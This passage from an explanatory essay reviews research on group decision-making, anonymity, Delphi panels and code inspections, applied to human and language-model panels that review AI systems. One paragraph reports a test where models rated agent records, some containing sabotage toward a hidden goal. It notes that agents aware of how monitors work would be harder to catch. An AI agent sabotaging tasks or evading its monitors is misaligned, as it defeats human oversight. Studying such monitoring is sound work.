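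The rooms also depended on skilled staff. Thirteen of the 17 organizations in the Arizona study called the facilitator's role important or crucial, and seven leaders wanted more instruction or a practice session. Briggs said that teams that used GroupSystems only for occasional, non-routine problems tended to stop using it. Teams that kept using it had a simple, repeated process and a manual that let the process continue when people left. A company without such a process had to maintain a computer room and a trained facilitator for meetings it seldom held.

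By 1999, people could join meetings in MeetingWorks, a competing system, through a web browser, and the makers of GroupSystems planned to rent out their software online. Groups no longer needed a special room, but they also no longer had to meet in the same place, which had helped groups make better decisions. Floyd Lewis, who described MeetingWorks at the same event, warned that remote members drop out more easily and that facilitators have more trouble explaining what each step requires.

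### Language models as facilitators

A language model could do some of the work that made the rooms expensive. It can sort hundreds of comments, and it is available for half-hour meetings that nobody would hire a facilitator for. In the early 1990s, long before these models, Moez Limayem built facilitation into the Minnesota software, making it a level 3 system. Groups got better results with it than with level 2 software because they understood the system better. The Minnesota researchers also found that human facilitators did better when they gave members some control over the tools than when they dictated every step.

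The best-known test with a language model is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on contested questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and selected one with broad support. Members criticized that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

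Others want to use language models in ordinary meetings. *Towards Group Decision Support with LLM-based Meeting Analysis* (2025) presents a system that reads the transcript of a discussion, lists the options, tracks how the decision develops and makes recommendations. Its developers tried it in case studies, which can reveal practical problems but not whether groups decide better with it. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (December 2025) proposed "AI teammates" that would record arguments and the evidence behind them, and might step in when a group was reaching consensus too quickly or too slowly. It called for experiments on when these systems help people reason together and when they distract, bias or intimidate them.

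A review panel needs a different measure of success from a citizens' group. A citizens' group discussing the voting age may want a statement that most members can accept. But suppose five reviewers are judging an AI system's proof. Four think it is sound, and the fifth has found a step that fails. A mediator looking for broad support might write that the proof is convincing overall but needs clarification in one place. All five might sign that statement, even though the proof is wrong. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not check facts.

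The older experiments show that a group can agree more and still make worse decisions. In Fjermestad's review, face-to-face groups reached more consensus and rated the quality of their results higher, but groups using a GSS made better decisions. Tests of AI facilitators for oversight should therefore use questions with known answers and count how often the group is right. If members only report how satisfied they are or how much they agree, a facilitator that plays down a valid objection will look successful.

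If the facilitator is the same kind of system as the one under review, both may have learned from similar data and have the same blind spots, so the facilitator could dismiss an objection that the reviewed system failed to anticipate. The facilitator would also have a lot of influence, because people with 300 comments to read will rely on its summary. In the earlier example of five reviewers who each hold one clue about an AI agent, a facilitator that left out two clues because it judged them routine would do as much harm as two reviewers keeping quiet.

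A panel can limit this risk by letting the software group comments but not delete or rewrite them. A person should read every objection that only one reviewer raised, since a summary is most likely to omit those. The organizer can also test the facilitator beforehand by adding valid objections to the transcript of an old meeting and counting how many appear in the summary.

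## What anonymity does to criticism and to decisions

Meeting software usually lets people comment anonymously. Its designers expected low-ranking members to object more freely, because nobody could hold it against them, and the others to judge each comment by its content, because they could not see who had written it. On a review panel, a junior engineer could then report a dangerous flaw in a system that the head of the department wants to release, and the panel would have to consider the flaw rather than the engineer's rank.

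Comparing the software with ordinary meetings cannot show whether this theory is right, because groups that use the software also type instead of speaking and follow a set agenda. In a fair test, all groups use the same software and differ only in whether their comments are labeled with names.

### Twelve experiments on hiding names

*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) combined 12 such experiments, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. It expresses each result as a correlation, r, between anonymity and the outcome. The value of r can range from −1 to 1. A positive value means that anonymous groups scored higher, and zero means no difference. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. If half the groups are anonymous, r corresponds to a gap of 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations between the average scores of the anonymous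 groups and the others.

| Outcome | Experiments | r | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 8 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Effectiveness, as rated by participants | 3 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| All comments | 9 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | 1.19 |

The average anonymous group made more critical remarks than about 88% of named groups, if the numbers follow a bell curve. But anonymous groups did not make better decisions, and their small gain in original solutions could be due to chance. The margin of error for anonymity's effect on decision quality runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so anonymity might still raise or lower decision quality by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

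These experiments were a weak test of the theory. Most participants were students in groups formed for the occasion, and sessions generally lasted no more than 40 minutes. Strangers who will never meet again have little to fear from one another even when they sign their comments, so anonymity might benefit colleagues who share a boss more, because they have more to fear. The measures of decision quality also varied. Two of the eight experiments rated suggestions, and another rated a written report.

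McLeod (1997), in *A Comprehensive Model of Anonymity in Computer-Supported Group Decision Making*, knew of only four published experiments on anonymity in groups that had to agree on an answer, and they generally found little effect. In one of them, Weisband and colleagues tested the theory about rank directly by putting people of different social status in the same groups. Hiding names did not change how much members participated or how much influence they had.

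### Critics in the same room

The effect of anonymity on criticism varied widely between experiments, and Postmes and Lea thought it might depend on whether participants could see one another. Jessup and Tansik had tested this in 1991 by seating some groups together and others apart. Anonymity made members more critical when they sat together (r = 0.34) and less critical when they sat apart (r = −0.65).

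Postmes and Lea then sorted all the results on criticism in this way, but their text contradicts their table. The text reports a strong effect of anonymity (0.68) in four cases where participants could not tell by sight who was who, and a weak one (0.19) in three cases where they could. In the table, the four are cases where participants were close together, and the three are cases where they were not. Postmes and Lea apparently swapped the two descriptions in the text. The table is almost certainly right, because the four results it lists as close together average 0.68, and Postmes and Lea themselves conclude that anonymity increases criticism only when people can see one another.

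The pattern is uncertain even with the labels corrected, because the three results for separated groups range from −0.65 to 0.48. But it gives an online panel some reason to doubt that hiding names will bring out more criticism.

It also matters whom people criticize. The largest effect, 0.79, came from an experiment that counted only negative remarks about the minority's position, which was correct. Without that experiment, the average effect on criticism falls from 0.51 to about 0.37.

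### Objections voiced and objections heeded

McLeod, Baron and colleagues reported that experiment in *The Eyes Have It* (1997). Each group worked on a hidden-profile task about an investment. According to StudySmart's *Anonymity & decision making*, a set of student notes on the experiment, three members of each group received part of the information about three companies. The fourth received all of it and so had reason to favor the right answer. Some groups met face to face, some typed under their names and some typed anonymously.

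The informed minority argued its case most often when anonymous, but changed the most minds and group decisions when meeting face to face. McLeod and colleagues concluded that conditions that help a minority speak may also weaken its influence.

Anonymity can bring out many more objections without improving decisions, because a flaw gets corrected only if someone raises it and the others accept the objection. Suppose a reviewer who has found a flaw mentions it half the time in an ordinary meeting and 80% of the time when typing anonymously. If the panel accepts 60% of such objections when it hears them in person and 35% when it reads them unsigned, it corrects 30% of the flaws in the ordinary meeting and 28% in the anonymous one.

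Typing may worsen decisions more than anonymity does. McLeod and colleagues' computer groups made about equally good decisions with and without names (r = 0.01 in Postmes and Lea's analysis). *Influence of Anonymity in a Group Problem-Solving Environment* (Sylvester, 2000) reports a similar pattern in a US Air Force experiment. Groups that met face to face generally made better decisions than groups that used the software. Computer groups did worse than face-to-face groups even when their comments and seats were labelled, so being identifiable cannot explain the difference.

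Software can also help a minority. In *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* (Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor, 1997), an experiment found that groups split into a majority and a minority made better decisions with the software than by talking, because it helped the minority overcome the majority's preference. The experiment did not test anonymity separately, so it does not show whether hiding names caused the improvement.

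The evidence is more favorable to anonymity when groups are producing ideas. Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990), in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, planted an accomplice in each group who typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the largest number of original solutions, and named groups with a supportive one produced the fewest. The average quality of solutions did not differ. The named groups with a supportive accomplice were nevertheless the most satisfied and rated their own effectiveness highest, so an organizer who relied on participants' ratings would have chosen the least productive arrangement.

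In a related experiment by Jessup, Connolly and Galegher (1990, *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*), anonymous members were more critical and probing, and built on one another's ideas more often. Both habits help groups list possible flaws, but studies have not found that anonymity helps them decide which flaws are real.

### How hiding names can strengthen a group's norms

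The designers of meeting software assumed that anonymity weakens a group's hold on its members. Postmes and Lea argue that it can also tighten it. Their explanation, the *social identity model of deindividuation effects*, separates two consequences of hiding names:

- *Less accountability.* The group cannot punish people it cannot identify, so members can ignore norms they dislike.
- *Depersonalization.* People who cannot see individual differences think of themselves and others more as members of a group. If they identify with that group, its norms influence them more.

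The main effect of anonymity depends on how panel members regard the group's norm. If everyone is proud to belong to the team that built a system, hiding names could make reviewers more loyal to the team. If they see themselves as inspectors whose job is to find faults, it could make them stricter. And if one member doesn't share the panel's enthusiasm, anonymity makes it safer for that person to say so.

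Postmes and Lea mention a group in which one anonymous member began typing silly comments and a second joined in. The third pleaded with them to return to the task, then gave up and joined in. The third member followed the group's new norm even though nobody could have punished them for continuing to work.

The 12 experiments did not measure norms, so they cannot confirm this explanation. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) provides better support. It combined 13 articles and found that anonymity slightly increased conformity (r = 0.16). The effect was larger when people could not see one another (0.33) and when they knew of a rival group (0.22, compared with 0.10 when they did not). A panel of company employees reviewing work that outside critics have attacked would know of such a group.

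McLeod's review describes managers from a company with a conservative culture who made less risky choices under pen names than under their own names. They may have felt more like representatives of the company. McLeod suggests instead that they doubted they were really anonymous, so they gave the answers the company would like.

In an experiment by Wilson and Jessup that McLeod cites, 76% of anonymous participants said they could not tell who had written which comment, but 82% were unsure whether others could. A reviewer who doubts that they are anonymous may keep quiet even if the software works perfectly.

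### A trial in scientific peer review

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent evidence, from experts reviewing real submissions to a 2022 conference on artificial intelligence. Each paper typically had three or four reviewers, who first assessed it separately and then discussed it in an online forum. The researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two conditions, one in which reviewers of the same paper saw one another's names and one in which they did not. Each condition had 289 reviewers and more than 300 papers that stayed in the process.

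Final decisions were closer to the scores of senior reviewers, such as professors, when reviewers could see each other's names. This supports the idea that hiding names reduces the influence of rank. But junior reviewers did not speak up more when anonymous. They wrote 0.58 posts per paper when anonymous and 0.57 when named, while senior reviewers wrote 0.49 when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Anonymous reviewers were no less polite than named ones.

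Nobody knows whether the decisions improved, because there is no independent standard for which papers deserved acceptance. The conference accepted 36% of papers in the anonymous condition and 37% in the other. If senior reviewers are better judges, reducing their influence could make decisions worse. The effect on their influence was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the experiment needs repeating.

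Panel members can still influence one another when names are hidden, if they see each other's verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers made-up scores that were presented as coming from other reviewers. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. A panel that wants independent judgments has to collect them before anyone sees the others' conclusions, whether or not it shows names.

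### Free objection and traceable responsibility

Anonymity has a drawback that these experiments were too short to measure. In 1974 RAND published a critique of its own Delphi method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*. Sackman objected that nobody can hold anonymous experts to account for their answers, and that Delphi studies accepted snap judgments on complex issues. These objections are related, because people who will never have to defend an answer have less reason to work on it.

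Holding the overseers of an AI system accountable requires knowing who made each judgment. If a panel approves a system that later does harm, investigators need to find out who checked what. An organizer also has to match judgments to people in order to give accurate reviewers more weight, or to notice that the most reassuring comments come from someone with a financial interest in the release. Names also help panel members evaluate each other's comments. If a warning about encryption is unsigned, the other members can't tell that it came from the panel's only cryptographer, and they may not know enough to judge it by content alone.

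Reviewers also need protection. In Rastogi and colleagues' survey, about 7% of respondents said they had experienced dishonest behavior that resulted from reviewers seeing one another's names. In one known form of fraud, a reviewer with a hidden conflict of interest passes the other reviewers' names to a paper's authors, who can then pressure those reviewers.

The conference used an arrangement that offers some of both. Even in the anonymous condition, where reviewers couldn't see one another's names, the *meta-reviewer* who oversaw the discussion of each paper could see them all. A company could copy this, but it wouldn't make the junior engineer any safer if the person who saw the names had power over the reviewers' careers, as the head of the department does.

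Reviewers could also use fixed pen names, which let readers follow one person's argument across a discussion and notice when five complaints come from a single reviewer. Someone outside the panel can keep a record of who used which name and consult it after an incident. But pen names protect people less than unsigned comments do. In Weisband and colleagues' experiment, 22% of participants in the anonymous groups worked out other members' social status despite the pen names. In the experiment from Postmes and Lea's collection that most strongly supported anonymity, groups with no labels produced more ideas than groups whose comments carried only a terminal number (r = 0.37). People also tend to undo complete anonymity themselves. In *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making*, McLeod (2000) found that anonymous groups invented ways to label one another during the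 discussion.

A panel could also change its anonymity rule partway through. Reviewers would first list possible flaws anonymously, since anonymity seems to help most with producing comments. A second reviewer would then check each objection, sign a short statement of the findings, and be responsible for confirming or dismissing it. The person who raised the objection could stay anonymous or come forward to argue for it. Coming forward may be worth the risk, since minority members in the study by McLeod and colleagues did much better in person. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure but not the whole. It may not hide much on a small panel, where everyone will guess who wrote a comment about encryption if only one member knows cryptography.

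## How Delphi works and how accurate it is

In RAND's Delphi procedure, panelists fill in questionnaires and see anonymous summaries of one another's answers instead of holding a discussion. The panel's result is a statistic, usually the median, so panelists don't have to agree.

People who oversee AI systems have many questions that might suit a Delphi panel, such as how many faults remain in a program or how likely a new model is to help criminals break into a hospital's computers.

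### One question, two rounds

Suppose an AI system has sorted 50,000 medical records into categories, and seven reviewers have to estimate how many it put in the wrong one. Each has checked a small sample. The true number is 300, but none of them knows that. The organizer proceeds as follows:

1. Each reviewer sends in an estimate without consulting the others.
2. The organizer works out the median and the *quartiles*, the two values that enclose the middle half of the estimates.
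3. The reviewers see these three numbers, but no names, and may revise their estimates.
4. The organizer takes the median of the revised estimates as the panel's answer, or runs another round.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 30 | 50 |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 60 |
| Reviewer C | 80 | 110 |
| Reviewer D | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer E | 150 | 150 |
| Reviewer F | 400 | 200 |
| Reviewer G | 900 | 400 |
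| Median | 100 | 110 |
| Quartiles | 50 and 400 | 60 and 200 |
| Error of the median | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Spread | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The table uses Dalkey's measure of error:

error = |ln(median / true value)|

A perfect answer has an error of 0. An error of 0.69 means the median is twice or half the true value, and 1.10 means it is three times or a third of it. Ratios suit these questions because guesses vary so much. In Dalkey's experiments, answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the estimates.

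Reviewers A, B, F and G moved closer to the median but stayed on the same side of it, which cannot change the median. The median rose only because Reviewer C crossed it, perhaps after remembering a type of record that the system handles badly. Reviewer F had started closest to the true number and moved away from it. The quartiles enclosed the true number in the first round but not in the second.

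### The experiments at RAND

In 1968 Dalkey's team began testing Delphi on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the experimenters could check.

Dalkey found that error kept falling as groups grew to 29 members, but he formed those groups by drawing individual answers at random. His result therefore shows the benefit of taking a median over more people, not of polling them twice. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found only two experiments that directly compared real Delphi panels of different sizes, with panels of three to 11 people. Neither experiment found that larger panels were consistently more accurate, and one tested only a single panel of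 each size.

To compare Delphi with discussion, Dalkey divided ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer into two groups of five. Each group discussed ten questions and answered ten others by questionnaire. In the discussions, a leader chosen at random had the group list what it knew, work out the answer in several ways and try to agree. The questionnaires came closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions. Dalkey acknowledged that this result is not statistically significant. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

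Dalkey relied instead on several results that supported the same conclusion. In Campbell's study of business forecasting, Delphi groups predicted 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups that worked however they liked, and did worse on two. Campbell then had all the groups meet and discuss some of their forecasts. Discussion made seven of the Delphi groups' nine forecasts worse but improved six of the other groups' nine. Discussion may therefore improve the forecasts of people who have not yet pooled their views and worsen the forecasts of those who have, though 18 forecasts are too few to be sure.

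Answers improved more often than they got worse in a second round. Across 11 groups, Dalkey counted 89 medians that became more accurate after feedback, 51 that became less accurate and 80 that did not change. The feedback seems to have mattered more than the chance to think again. When students reconsidered 40 questions without feedback, the median improved on 13 and got worse on 16.

Dalkey also grouped the questions by the spread of the first answers and found that average error rose roughly in proportion to spread, which makes disagreement a warning sign. But across individual questions, the correlation between spread and error was just 0.26, so a panel that agreed closely could still be far off. Errors were also larger than they would have been if the students had guessed at random around the true value, which means the students shared a bias.

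Similarly, students who said they were sure of their answers were not reliably more accurate than the others, and picking the most confident students never produced a better group. But a group's average confidence was a useful guide to which of its answers to trust. A review panel could therefore record how sure its members are without giving the most confident ones more weight.

### Agreeing faster than getting it right

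Almanac questions have answers that somebody already knows, whereas organizations mostly use Delphi for questions about the future. For *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971), Dalkey and Brown therefore had 151 UCLA students make forecasts in May 1969 for the next six months or so. The questions included how many minutes the first astronaut to step out would spend on the moon's surface and how many games the Detroit Tigers would lose that season. There were eight groups of about 20 students, and each group answered half of the 40 questions in two rounds. The researchers later found usable answers to 32 questions.

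| | Improved | Stayed the same | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier almanac questions | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Forecasts | 35% | 54% | 11% |

Feedback harmed the forecasts less often than it had harmed the almanac answers, but the forecasts improved only slightly. In the groups that gave single-number estimates, average error fell by 4 to 5% between rounds in both kinds of experiment. On the forecasts it fell from 1.00 to 0.96, so a typical answer went from being off by a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 2.6.

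The students' disagreement shrank much more. Dalkey and Brown divided each question's error by its spread and found that this ratio rose between rounds on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the error hardly changed, the spread must have fallen by nearly half. They called this *overconvergence*, meaning that the answers moved closer together than the gain in accuracy justified.

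Overconvergence makes agreement misleading. In the first round, panelists answer separately, so a wide spread suggests that they know little. On the forecasts, spread and error had a correlation of 0.63. In the second round, the spread also depends on how far people have moved toward the median, which they would do whether or not it was right. Suppose the organizer in the medical records example knows from similar panels that the error is usually about 0.93 times the spread, as it was in the first round. From the second-round spread, the organizer would expect an error of 0.66, or a factor of about two, but the panel's answer is off by a factor of nearly three.

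The same thing could happen when a panel estimates the chance that an AI system will cause serious harm. If the first estimates run from 1% to 40% and the second from 4% to 9%, a report that gives only the second range will make the risk look well understood. Whoever decides whether to release the system should see both ranges. Another option, suggested by Dalkey, is to tell panelists only where their own answer ranked, so that they have no number to move toward.

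In 1970 Turoff proposed the *policy Delphi* for organizers who want to bring out opposing positions rather than reach convergence. It uses the same rounds of questionnaires. Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, reviewed 164 policy Delphi studies and found that their analyses often neglected how confident the panelists were.

### Who changes their mind

Dalkey divided the people answering each question into *holdouts*, who kept their first estimate, and *swingers*, who changed it. Holdouts tended to be near the median, and their first estimates were more accurate on average than the swingers'. When swingers move toward the rest of the group, they also move toward the holdouts, so the group's average improves.

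That accounts for only part of the improvement. Among people whose answers were equally far from the median, those farther from the truth changed their answers more, as if they partly knew they were wrong. Dalkey wrote of a "pull of the median" and a weaker "pull of the true". When a group's first answer was very accurate, changing it usually made it worse.

Drawing reviewers toward the median is useful when outlying answers are mostly bad guesses, but harmful when an outlier has found a problem the others missed. Suppose a cryptographer who alone knows that a program's encryption is broken estimates the risk at 90%, while everyone else says 5%. Seeing the group's answers puts pressure on the cryptographer to lower the estimate, and refusing to do so has almost no effect on the median. The others see a quartile or two but never learn that the encryption is broken.

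Sharing panelists' reasons did not improve accuracy when Dalkey tested it. He asked panelists with outlying answers to explain them, then showed everyone the explanations. But the panelists were students guessing at almanac facts, so their reasons were mostly further guesses, and Dalkey thought that hard information might work better. Dalkey and Brown report experiments in which some groups received an additional relevant fact before the second round. Their average error fell by 37%, from 1.28 to 0.81, compared with 5% in the other groups. A Delphi panel that reviews an AI system should therefore circulate evidence, such as the faulty line of code, along with the numbers.

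Bolger and colleagues studied how people respond to other people's reasons when making yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each of 252 people answered ten questions and then read six to 18 other answers with written reasons. Two thirds of these answers always contradicted the reader's own. The researchers took the answers from earlier participants, so they could fix the size of the majority and recruit far fewer people than real panels would have required.

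People changed just over one in ten of their answers at most, even when the majority against them was two to one. Dalkey and Brown's students had revised more than half of their estimates, but adjusting a number slightly is easier than changing a yes to a no. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed their answers more often, but people who had been less confident did not.

Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so the feedback did not make the forecasts more accurate overall. But the test put Delphi at a disadvantage, because on eight of the ten questions most people had started with the right answer and the experiment then showed them a majority for the wrong one. Accuracy would have fallen if people with right and wrong answers had been equally willing to switch. It did not fall, which suggests that people with wrong answers were more willing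 to switch, a weak form of Dalkey's "pull of the true".

### Delphi compared with other methods

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that talked freely in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

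The evidence that Delphi improves on a plain average is much firmer than the evidence that it beats a meeting. If each study were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 against an average only about 0.6% of the time, but at least five of six against a meeting about 11% of the time. The tallies don't measure the size of the gain, and the RAND results suggest that the gain over an average is small. Rowe and Wright add that laboratory versions differ from the original idea of Delphi, for example in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they receive. They think a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better.

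In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) re-tallied the studies that compared Delphi with free discussion. Five studies had favored Delphi and one had favored discussion. After they removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, the count was three to one. If each of those four results were a coin flip, Delphi would do at least that well about 31% of the time.

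They then ran their own comparison with 227 students in 44 groups, mostly of four to six people. The groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900. Eleven groups used each of four methods: an ordinary meeting; the nominal group technique, in which people estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again; a two-round Delphi with written comments; and a *prediction market*, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the right answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate.

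| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.6 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.9 |
| Prediction market | 7.1 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.2 |

Overall, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. It was also the only method that significantly beat the average of its members' own earlier estimates. The experiment had 11 groups per method, so it could easily have missed a real advantage. The conditions were also favorable to meetings, because the students had no bosses in the room and knew much the same things.

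Participants preferred the methods that let them talk to each other. They rated the nominal group technique highest on most questions about the process, with meetings generally second. Yet people in the face-to-face meetings were the least confident in their group's answers, and Delphi panelists were the most confident. A panel that needs its members' cooperation afterwards could reasonably choose the nominal group technique, which was nearly as accurate as Delphi here and much more popular.

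### Sackman's case against Delphi

Sackman thought that organizations should stop using Delphi. In a critique for RAND, he drew on about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for questionnaires and experiments. He argued that, by those standards, Delphi studies used vague questions and had no repeatable way of deciding who counted as an expert. Experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable results. He called the agreement that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also held that Delphi forecasts would remain suspect until researchers tied them to outcomes that others could verify.

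Dalkey and Brown had done some of this checking three years before Sackman's report, and Rowe and Wright's tally later added much more. But many of these tests used students and questions whose answers would soon be known. They do not show that a panel of engineers can foresee technology 20 years ahead, which is what many organizations wanted from Delphi. *Should we trust the oracle?* (Kreling, 1977) describes one real forecast, made in 1969. When the forecast's contributors looked back years later, their predictions had proved too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

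Sackman was largely right about suggestion. RAND's own experiments had found that panelists moved toward the median much more than toward the truth. But his broader conclusion, that the results of most Delphi studies were probably unreliable, went further than his evidence, and he conceded that it was "suggested, but not proven". He also did not systematically compare Delphi with its competitors. Delphi could fall short of good scientific practice and still be better than the committee that would otherwise make the decision.

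The experiments support a modest use of Delphi, in which an organizer collects separate estimates, lets people revise them once, and takes the median. They don't support treating the resulting agreement as evidence that the panel is right.

### Language models as panelists

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds with a human Delphi panel typically take three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They replaced the panel with a language model that answered as five different experts, and had a model summarize the answers between rounds.

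They first tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where they could check the answers. The panels had to predict how often an AI agent would succeed, based on a description of the agent and other agents' scores. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, both leading models when they came out in 2025, were off by about five percentage points on average. The panels answered only once, so this result is better evidence about the models than about Delphi. The models also relied heavily on being told which agents they were judging. On two of the benchmarks, their predictions were worse than useless when the researchers hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark.

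Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of different ability. The human panels differed from each other by about 17 percentage points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5 points. In another study, both models' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median. Nobody knows the true values in either case, so agreement with people is only indirect evidence that the models are accurate.

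Panels of simulated experts also converge too much. In a study of ransomware, simulated experts that ran on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. When the same simulated expert ran on two different models, the answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

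Adding more simulated experts does not solve this problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist, but all were copies of one small OpenAI model. If they behaved like Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts, the panel was much less diverse than its job titles suggest.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether a second round makes models more accurate on questions with known answers. The researchers gave 202 forecasting questions to groups of three models, which then read one another's forecasts and reasoning. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, their error fell by about 4%, measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Groups of three copies of one model did not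 improve. Only one of the four conditions gave a statistically significant gain, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern with small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models first answered separately and then exchanged short messages until they agreed. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar, the answer a group agreed on had a squared error 16% lower than the average of its members' first answers. Talking did not make groups of copies of a single model more accurate. Mixed groups also improved when their members saw only one another's numbers, as in the simplest form of Delphi, but less than when they talked. This is the opposite of Dalkey's conclusion about people, perhaps because models do not worry about rank or embarrassment.

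They also tested the same models on a small oversight task. The models read 50 records of an AI agent at work, half of which contained sabotage in pursuit of a hidden goal, and rated how suspicious each looked. On the 25 records with sabotage, the ratings that groups agreed on were more accurate than averages of separate ratings. The models hardly ever rated the harmless records as suspicious, so discussion had nothing to improve there. Real monitoring is likely to be harder, especially if the agent has information about how the monitors work.

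Copies of one model can forecast more accurately after a second round if they have read different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, used three copies of a small OpenAI model to answer 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents on each question and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons. The resulting forecasts had Brier scores 12 to 18% better than the strongest alternative methods, and most of the benefit of the exchange disappeared when all the copies read the same documents.

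Schneider and Schramm had also given each model different facts and found no additional gain. But the facts had not improved the models' forecasts even before the models saw one another's answers, so there may have been little worth sharing. Both results fit the research on hidden profiles, which shows that people also gain most from an exchange when each knows something useful that the others do not.

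Matching what experts have already published is an easier test. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions published by panels of human experts, though it lacked their practical experience. Those conclusions may have been in the model's training data. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) calls it a fundamental problem that nobody knows precisely what information a model already has.

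### Forecasting the progress of AI

Governments and companies need to know how capable AI systems will soon be in order to plan how to oversee them, so they often ask experts. Suppose a panel of seven experts forecasts the best AI system's score on a hard mathematics test in two years' time. Six members give figures between 20% and 40%, the seventh says 85%, and the best system later scores 90%.

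Delphi would probably not correct this error. When nearly everyone underestimates progress, the median is too low, and the feedback pulls the one outlier who expects faster progress toward that median. A second round could increase agreement among the panel without making its forecast much more accurate.

Forecasting is especially hard when a new system goes beyond anything the panel has seen. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz's model panels were furthest off when predicting the success of an agent that outperformed every agent in their briefing. New facts, such as unpublished results from inside an AI company, could help such a panel if a member knows them and is free to share them.

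## How teams find faults in code and accounts

Most of the experiments so far asked groups to estimate a number, choose an option or solve a puzzle. People who oversee an AI system more often have to search a long piece of work for faults, without knowing how many there are, if any. Software engineers and auditors do this as part of their jobs. Software engineers can usually assume that whoever wrote the program wants them to find its faults, but the managers whose accounts auditors check may be hiding something.

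### Fagan's inspections

In a *software inspection*, people look for faults by reading a program rather than running it. The best-known procedure comes from IBM, where Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described it in 1976. A team of four is usually enough: the program's designer, the coder who wrote it, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project. They work in five steps:

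1. *Overview.* The team learns what the program is supposed to do.
2. *Preparation.* Each member studies the documents alone, along with a list of the kinds of error that recent inspections found most often.
3. *Inspection.* The team meets. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud and covers every piece of logic at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error and its severity, and nobody spends time looking for solutions.
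4. *Rework.* The author fixes the errors.
5. *Follow-up.* The moderator checks the fixes. If they changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Sessions last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.

Fagan reported that inspections of a 4,439-line program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand lines. Later testing found another eight per thousand, and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the errors found by then.

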